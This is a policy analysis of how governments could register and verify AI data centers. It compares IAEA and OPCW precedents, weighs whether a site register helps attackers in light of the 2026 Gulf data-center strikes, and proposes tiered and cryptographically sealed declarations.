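In September 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence services had been watching the site. Iran said that it had declared Fordow earlier than the old rule required, but it probably made the declaration because it knew that others had found the site.

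Inspections were more important in a later case. Acting partly on tips from other governments, the IAEA used the Additional Protocol to take samples at three suspicious places in Iran. It found particles of processed uranium at all of them, confirming the suspicion about two decades late. The agency's board then asked for a full assessment. The resulting report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), concluded that several undeclared locations had belonged to an organized nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s.

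Inspectors can also lose track of material that a country has declared. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. In July, the agency reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month (IAEA, 2025). Its director general told the board in November that inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities, but the agency still needed access to the damaged sites and Iran's enriched uranium (IAEA, 2025). For those five months, there was little evidence of where the uranium was beyond Iran's own statements.

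Code 3.1 shows that a registration law for data centers needs to specify when the duty to register begins. If it begins only when a site switches on, an operator can keep a half-built campus secret without breaking any rule. Starting the duty at the decision to build makes secret construction itself a violation, so officials don't have to prove what the owner meant to do there.

### Syria's chemical declaration

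Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under threat of American military strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus. It declared its chemical weapons, and other countries destroyed the stocks it shipped abroad. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

Syria's declaration was seriously incomplete. From 2014, OPCW specialists compared it with samples, documents and interviews, and repeatedly asked Syria to explain the differences. Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities, work on six more chemical agents and a substantial number of munitions. In this case, inspectors rather than foreign intelligence exposed many of the gaps.

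The OPCW couldn't make Syria fill the gaps in its chemical weapons declaration. By May 2026, it had resolved only seven of the 26 issues it had raised, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 after it missed a 90-day deadline to answer, but that didn't make Syria fill the gaps either.

The situation changed when President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities let inspectors visit suspected sites, handed over boxes of documents and helped them interview former weapons experts. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW now had information on more than 100 others that might have been connected with them. In May 2026, its inspectors reported finding dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets.

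They verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The OPCW had restored Syria's rights a month earlier, as Abdulghany describes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*.

Some evidence may be permanently lost. Syria had reported 75 undeclared cylinders at a site near Aleppo, but they disappeared before inspectors could examine them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Computer chips would be even easier to move. If an operator admits that it left a cluster off its declaration, officials should secure the site before discussing the paperwork.

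Syria's case also shows that a declaration can remain uncorrected for 12 years after inspectors find it false. Members of an AI agreement would need to decide in advance what happens when a country's answers are inconsistent. They could, for example, refuse to sell it more chips until it explains the inconsistency. The OPCW had no comparable way to pressure Syria's government.

### What carries over to data centers

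The Chemical Weapons Convention's graded thresholds would suit AI data centers well. Under Schedule 2, a plant must file a declaration at a tenth of the amount that allows an inspection. The OPCW therefore learns about plants before they are large enough to inspect, and a company gains little by staying just below the inspection threshold. An AI agreement could use the same two steps, with declarations from 5 MW and inspections from 50 MW.

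The schedules also grade chemicals by type. A kilogram of BZ triggers the same duty as 200 tonnes of solvent because BZ is so much more dangerous. Grading AI chips this way is harder because the same chip can be used to train a frontier model one week and answer customers' questions the next. Regulators could put clusters with very fast connections in a stricter class, but a rule based on link speed would go out of date.

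Private ownership does not prevent declarations, because both treaties bind governments, which pass the duties on to companies. Britain's 350 or so chemical organizations include universities and small firms, and one government office has run the system since 1997. If the OPCW's model can handle 5,500 facilities, an AI agency could probably handle the hundred or so largest data centers.

Cost shouldn't be a serious problem either. The IAEA had about $150 million for verification in 2022, or roughly $115,000 for each of 1,300 locations. An AI agency could spend ten times as much per site on 100 data centers and still need less money than the IAEA. Baker also roughly estimates that direct inspection costs would be similar or lower. These estimates cover visits but not the research needed to make inspections of AI chips reliable.

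Both systems also cover equipment that has mostly peaceful uses. They let chemical plants and nuclear power stations keep operating while inspectors look for a small number of forbidden activities. Supporters of AI declarations want the same arrangement. It depends on inspectors being able to recognize the forbidden activity, and the comparison with AI is weaker on that point.

### What doesn't carry over

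Uranium and nerve agents leave physical traces, so a cloth wiped over a surface in Iran could pick up evidence that contradicted the government's account years later, but a chip that finished a forbidden training run last month looks exactly like one that didn't. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear inspectors rely on measurements any trained expert can check, while whole AI systems have no comparable test that can reliably show harm in advance.

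This is a problem more for declarations of use than for declarations of ownership, which inspectors can check by counting chips. Only six of the 200 chemical inspections in 2024 involved samples, but a plant manager who knows that inspectors could take one has a reason to comply. Without secure logs or special hardware, a data center operator would have much less to fear from an inspection.

AI has no stable equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and engineering that change slowly, while the computing power needed for a given AI ability seems to fall threefold a year. If the plutonium requirement fell that fast, 8 kg would shrink to about 300 g in three years, and IAEA inspectors would have to replace many of their methods.

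The IAEA's inspection timetable doesn't suit data centers either. The agency can inspect some nuclear material once a year because turning that material into a weapon takes a long time. A data center needs no such conversion, so Larkfield's main tenant could start its 23-day training run on chips that had been serving customers the day before. Inspectors who came once a month could miss the whole run, so they would need continuous monitoring or records that the operator couldn't alter.

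Annual declarations suit the chemical industry because it changes slowly. The number of British organizations declaring plants in the fourth class fell from 153 in 1998 to 66 in 2025, a change an official could follow with a yearly form. By contrast, the record for computing power at a single AI site has been doubling every seven months. If a data center opened in January 2026 and its operator reported only on the past year, the site might not appear in a declaration until March 2027. Requiring notice when the decision to build is made, as the later version of Code 3.1 does, would work much better, with quarterly updates once the site opened.

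Workloads are also more sensitive than most of what inspectors see at a chemical plant. An inspector can't copy a factory after learning that it makes 5,000 tonnes of solvent, but can copy a model after obtaining its weights. Worries about spying have limited earlier agreements too. Baker writes that the Soviet Union rejected inspections for this reason in the arms talks of the early 1970s, and the two sides relied on satellites instead.

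### Starting with a weak system

Baker is nevertheless fairly optimistic about verifying limits on AI training. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties would be no worse than those governments have already managed in nuclear arms control. That preparation means developing secure, affordable ways to inspect AI chips without exposing the data on them, and setting up a limited system early, with powers that governments can quickly extend.

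The history supports the second idea. The IAEA's safeguards covered some nuclear exports before they covered all of a country's nuclear material. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones. Each step gave officials experience and made the next one less alarming. By the same logic, a yearly exchange of data center addresses would be worthwhile even if it couldn't catch a determined cheat.

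The weak point in this argument is how long reform takes. Governments needed six years after the Gulf War to agree on the Additional Protocol, and many countries still haven't adopted it. Six years ago, the best-known language model was GPT-3. If an AI agreement gave inspectors more power only after a violation like Iraq's, the reform might come long after the danger had changed. Negotiators could include the right to visit undeclared sites from the beginning, even if the first declarations listed only addresses, owners and approximate chip counts.

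## Whether a list of sites helps attackers

Even a declaration limited to addresses, owners and rough chip counts would show anyone who obtained it where a country's most valuable computers are. Opponents of registration worry that saboteurs, spies or hostile governments would use it. Since March 2026, they have been able to cite a war in which one side bombed data centers.

### What an attacker would gain

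Many of the facts in a register would seem harmless on their own. A planning file gives an address, a utility filing gives the size of a power line, and a press release names a customer. Collecting these facts is slow, and the collector can't tell how many are missing. An official register would be nearly complete, operators would face fines for mistakes in it, and anyone who stole it could sort the sites by size in seconds.

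Different attackers would use different information from the list. Someone who wanted to steal a model would look up which building its developer rents. A foreign intelligence service might care more about expansion plans, since it is easier to tamper with equipment or place an employee before a building opens. A saboteur might look for one substation that supplies several sites.

A register would probably help the weakest attackers most, because a small extremist group lacks the satellites and analysts that a major power has. If the list were stolen, the damage would also last, because nobody could recall it and a company can't move a 150 MW building.

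### The strikes in the Gulf

Before sunrise on March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning, and Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) cites an AWS statement that a drone had struck near it. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iran's Fars News Agency called the Bahrain attack deliberate and said it was meant to reveal what such centers do for enemy forces. Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region. Kahn writes that these are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in a conflict.

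Tasnim, a news agency with ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, then published a list of about 30 American technology sites in the Middle East as "new targets" (Desmarais, Euronews, 2026). Around April 1, another strike reportedly damaged AWS's operations in Bahrain (Pattanaik, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, 2026). In July, Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's main data hub there with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026).

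Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reports that Amazon data centers in both countries were still offline in September, months after the strikes. Some customers permanently lost data, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026).

Iran seems to have found a target without an official register. On April 3, the Revolutionary Guard released a video threatening the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI plans to use. The video begins with a blurred satellite view and then switches to sharp night-vision footage, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google" (The Next Web, 2026). Blurring satellite images evidently doesn't hide a construction site that large from a government with drones.

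Iran probably didn't have a list of tenants. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the data centers it hit. Cloud companies don't publish their clients' names or say where each client's work runs, and they can move that work between sites. If a register had shown which building served the US military, Iran could have chosen its targets much better.

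Tenant records might also protect some sites. Under the law of war, a data center with only civilian users is not a lawful target. One that also serves a military can be, if the military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians. RUSI points out that an attacker can't reliably tell which kind a site is. A government could use tenant records to publish a list of purely civilian data centers, much as hospitals display a red cross. But an enemy would have little reason to believe the list, and every site left off would look like a military one.

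The strikes also strengthen the case for a register that only officials can read. According to RUSI, most governments don't know in detail which critical services depend on which data centers, or where those data centers are. Without this information, a government can't decide which sites most need air defenses or which hospitals need a backup elsewhere.

### Threats between rivals

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the great powers may come to threaten each other's AI sites as a matter of policy. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate every other country, or lose control of it and endanger them all, so rivals would have a strong reason to stop it. Sabotaging a huge, fragile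 project is much easier than protecting one, they say, so rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks, and bomb the data centers if those failed. Knowing this, no country would make an open bid for superintelligence. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

If they are right, a register affects the military balance between rivals. Declaring a site tells a rival where to strike, but it may also make a strike less likely, because a government that can't see what is happening in a rival's data centers may assume the worst and attack one that was only serving customers. The paper recommends more transparency between rivals and putting the largest data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

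The theory has weak points. An attack on a data center in a nuclear-armed country could start a much larger war, so a threat to bomb one may not be believable. It is also hard to tell from outside when a rival is close to superintelligence. Satellites can already find most of the largest sites, so for both deterrence and reassurance, addresses matter less than what the chips are doing. Even if the theory is correct, it gives little reason to keep addresses secret, though it does give a strong reason to be careful with information about training runs.

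### What isn't already public

An outsider could use permits and satellite images, as Epoch AI does, to find Larkfield, the invented 150 MW data center, and estimate its IT power at between 107 and 210 MW. An attacker would need less precision than that to bomb it. A register would reveal more about smaller and less conspicuous sites.

Listing each building's capacity would give attackers only a little new information. They can already estimate it by counting the chillers on each roof, although the count won't show whether the halls below are full.

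Listing tenants would give attackers much more information. Thieves and enemy planners would both want to know that one developer uses 70 percent of the chips at Larkfield and that those chips are all in the north building, which a satellite image doesn't show.

Details of the site's protection would be the most dangerous addition, because they are hard to observe and directly useful to attackers. They include guard schedules, network diagrams, security test results and the amount of spare equipment. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, says an attacker could take a data center fully offline by knocking out "some of the chillers." The number of chillers needed depends on how many spares the site has, which an image doesn't show.

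### Stealing the register

Laws against disclosure don't stop hackers, as the US government learned from its register of dangerous chemical plants. Plants that held certain chemicals had to report them to the Department of Homeland Security through an online system called the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. The riskiest, more than 3,000 of them, also submitted security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. In January 2024, a hacker got into the system through a flaw in remote-access equipment made by Ivanti and installed a program that allowed them to return.

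The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the system, found no evidence that the hacker had taken any data. The files were encrypted, and the hacker doesn't seem to have reached the keys. But CISA couldn't rule out access to the security plans, the weakness assessments and the personal details of people the plants had submitted for terrorism checks. It notified the companies in June, about five months after the break-in.

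Congress had let the program's legal authority lapse in July 2023, six months before the break-in, so CISA could no longer require plants to follow the plans it was still storing. A law that creates a register of data centers should therefore specify what happens to the register's data if the law expires.

An international agency would be an even more attractive target. In April 2018, Dutch officials caught and expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who were outside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. A treaty body that held every member's tenant lists would have to expect such attempts regularly.

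### How other fields handle sensitive records

American law offers several models, and each one limits who can use the information as well as who can steal it.

The chemical plant program had its own category of secret, Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information. Only people with special training and a need to know could read it, and it was exempt from freedom of information requests. Officials could share it with local police and fire departments. When such records are kept apart, agencies may not compare them. In 2013, a fertilizer warehouse in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. Its owner had told a state agency that the warehouse could hold 270 tons of ammonium nitrate but had never reported to Homeland Security, which didn't know the warehouse should have been in its program. A routine comparison of the two lists would have revealed the missing entry, though secrecy rules didn't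 cause the explosion.

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects information that companies volunteer about weaknesses in systems such as power grids. Officials who disclose it can go to prison for up to a year. Agencies can't use it directly in a civil case against a company that submitted it in good faith, which encourages honesty but makes enforcement harder. The act generally doesn't cover information that a regulator could have demanded, so a compulsory data center register would need its own protection.

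Under the Clean Air Act, about 15,000 facilities had to describe their worst possible chemical accident, including how far a gas cloud would spread and how many people lived within reach. The Environmental Protection Agency planned to put these scenarios on the internet. The FBI objected that terrorists could use them to choose targets, and Congress blocked online publication in 1999. As a compromise, the government set up at least 50 reading rooms, where a visitor who shows identification can read the scenarios for up to ten facilities a month. Visitors may take notes but not make photocopies. They can also read the files for facilities near where they live or work.

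The reading rooms work reasonably well for a resident who is worried about one plant. They are nearly useless for national research, since a visitor who read ten files a month would need 125 years to read 15,000. An attacker could still find a target, but would have to show identification first. A data center register could use the same system for building plans, but officials would have to keep the rooms open and convenient enough to use.

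The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex lets countries mark what they submit as confidential. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and the organization has to store inspection data, as far as it can, in a form that doesn't directly identify the facility. But members routinely receive each other's declarations, because a declaration wouldn't reassure rivals who couldn't read it. An AI treaty would face the same problem, and could keep one country's data from the others only to the extent that they trusted the treaty's inspectors.

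The Commerce Department's proposed rule of 2024 would have relied on the Defense Production Act, which, according to the Federal Register notice, bars officials from disclosing what companies submit unless the president decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense. An official who deliberately violates this ban faces up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The ban protects companies from leaks and information requests, but not from hackers. The department hadn't decided how to store the data and asked the public for suggestions. It planned to receive the first notices by email.

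### The dispute over the European database

The European Union keeps site-level data secret for a different reason. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires the European Commission and national governments to keep all information on individual data centers confidential because disclosure would affect operators' "commercial interests," and it doesn't mention sabotage.

*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that the clause came from the industry. In its draft of December 2023, the Commission said only that it would publish the data in aggregated form. Early in 2024, Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope each proposed the same article making individual entries confidential, and the final text contained it almost word for word. An EU official told the reporters that the Commission had analyzed the comments it received and adopted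 a text that reflected them. Microsoft said it supports greater transparency while protecting confidential business information.

Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could break EU transparency rules. Their main concern is the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives people a right to environmental information. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam thinks officials should decide case by case what deserves protection, rather than presume that everything does. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to drop the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

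The nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports has filed a complaint about this with the committee that oversees the convention. Its reporters had filed information requests in all 27 EU countries, according to *Data Centre Silence* (Lighthouse Reports, 2026). The committee was due to decide in November 2026 whether to consider the complaint, according to *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026).

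The European Commission has presented a label that would grade each data center from A to G on energy efficiency, water use and clean power, starting in summer 2027. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) objects that the grades reflect efficiency ratios and hide the totals. A huge site can use water efficiently and still drain a small river. The Commission is also taking comments on minimum performance standards until December 14 (European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026)).

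Sources close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that it fears operators would stop reporting if it published their data. That is possible, but reporting has been poor even with the data kept secret. By April 2026, only about 770 data centers had reported, or 36 percent of those that should, and the Commission considered only 80 percent of the data reliable.

The clause has not kept the sites hidden either. On December 3, 2026, Investigate Europe and its partners published a database of about 2,900 existing and planned data centers in 32 countries. Schmidt and Joyner (2026) say in *Revealed* that the reporters used commercial sources, operators' statements, planning documents, national databases and satellite images. The environmental figures are estimates. The public therefore has the addresses, which are of some use to an attacker, but still lacks measurements of water use, which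 would be of almost no use to one.

Operators must report to the European database how much spare power and cooling equipment they have. That entry should be kept secret because it would help someone planning to disable a site. A security rule would withhold it but allow the water figures to be published, whereas the commercial clause keeps both secret.

### A register in tiers

A register could set separate rules for each field. In the design below, the regulator sees everything except the sealed security records.

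| Field | Who else sees it | Precision | Delay | What oversight loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address, owner and operator | Everyone | Exact | None, starting with the permit application | Almost nothing |
| Electricity and water use | Everyone | Yearly total for the site | Three months after the year ends | Neighbors can't see summer peaks |
| Computing capacity | Everyone | A broad band, such as 100,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents | Six months | Outsiders can't catch moderate underreporting |
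| Capacity by building | Inspectors | Exact | None | Researchers can't check official figures building by building |
| Power and cooling layout | Inspectors, the utility and the fire service | Full plans | None for them; never public | Neighbors have to trust officials' judgment of the backup systems |
| Tenants | Everyone, eventually | Names of tenants with more than 10 percent of the chips | Two years | Voters learn late who benefited from a permit or subsidy |
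| Large training runs | Everyone, as a national count | Number of runs per year | Three months after the year ends | Outsiders can't tell whether officials ignored a worrying run |
| Security measures | Inspectors, at the site | Full records | Sealed until an inspection | Officials can't spot a weakness that many sites share |

Delaying publication helps only with information that goes out of date. A two-year-old list of Larkfield's tenants may no longer be accurate, and the training runs from that year are over. The cooling system will probably stay the same for much longer, so publishing its layout late would be nearly as harmful as publishing it now. If a tenant has a 15-year lease, a two-year delay wouldn't protect it much, and the regulator might have to extend the delay.

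Publishing only approximate locations has limits too. The European database records only the municipality where a data center stands, which hides a small server room in Paris but not a 150 MW campus outside a village.

If the register named every large tenant except military ones, each blank would reveal a military site. It would be safer to withhold all tenants' names for the same two years and then group the sensitive tenants with other customers under a general label.

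The regulator should store the tiers in separate systems, so that someone who broke into one wouldn't get the rest. The system that lists tenants could identify sites only by number, and the key linking numbers to addresses could stay on a computer with no outside connection. This would slow staff down, especially in an emergency, so the duty officer would need a way to look up one site quickly. The regulator could also delete old building plans and security reports it no longer needed, though this would make long-term investigations harder.

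The public would see little about tenants and training runs, so somebody independent has to check how officials use those entries. A legislative committee or outside auditor could read a sample from every tier and publish how many entries were wrong, how many warnings officials received, and how long they took to respond. Each outside reader could leak the entries, but without any, nobody would find out if the regulator stopped doing its job.

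### Sealed declarations

A sealed declaration lets an operator commit itself to an answer now and reveal it only if inspectors ask. The simplest version is a signed document in a tamper-evident envelope. Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a digital version for nuclear weapons in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019). For Larkfield, it might work like this:

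1. The operator writes a record of one building, with its chip count, tenants and security measures, and adds a long random number.
2. A computer turns the record into a short code called a hash. The same record always produces the same hash, but nobody can work backward from the hash to the record.
3. The operator gives the regulator the hash and keeps the record.
4. Months later, inspectors choose the building, and the operator hands over the record and the random number.
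5. The inspectors compute the hash again. If the operator has changed even one digit, it won't match.
6. If it matches, they compare the record with the building.

The random number prevents a thief from guessing what a record contains. Without it, if a record held only a chip count below 100,000 and one of ten chip models, a thief could compute all million possible hashes in about a second and see which one matched.

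This method suits a treaty between rivals, because a country could commit to a full list of its sites without handing over a list of targets. It could then reveal the entries gradually as trust grew. A hacker who broke into the treaty body's systems would find only meaningless codes.

Sealing the records greatly weakens oversight, however. Officials can't look for missing chips by adding up sealed chip counts or comparing them with sales records. They also can't call an operator whose address is in a sealed file. If inspectors open only eight of 100 records a year, they have an 8 percent chance of finding a single false record. If ten records are false, the chance of finding at least one is about 58 percent. Opening records also wouldn't reveal a site that the operator never reported.

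Sealing makes sense for security measures, which officials rarely need until they visit. A domestic regulator should receive chip counts and tenants' names unsealed. A treaty could seal the chip count for each building but require an open national total. If inspectors suspected cheating, they could check the total by having the country open all its records at once. The rules would also have to treat refusing to open a record, or losing the random number needed to open it, as a violation.

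### How to test the objection

A government could measure how much each tier would help an attacker. It could ask one team of security experts to identify the most damaging targets in a region using only public sources. A second team would do the same task with the proposed public tier as well, and a third would get the complete register, as if someone had stolen it. Referees would compare how long each team took and how many sites, tenants and shared weak points it identified correctly. If the second team did hardly better than the first, the government would have little security reason to withhold the public tier. The gap between the second and third teams would show how much the government should spend on protecting the rest of the register.

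The results would need to stay secret, but officials could publish the conclusion for each field. They would have to repeat the exercise every few years, because AI tools are making it easier to combine scattered public records, and this reduces how much a register would add to what attackers can already learn.

Europe will also provide some evidence on whether publication discourages reporting. Operators file by May 15 each year, and labels for individual data centers are due to start in summer 2027. If the share of operators that report falls sharply in May 2028, the Commission's fear will look justified. If it stays the same or rises, commercial secrecy will be harder to defend, and the Commission could limit confidentiality to the entries that would help someone attack a site.
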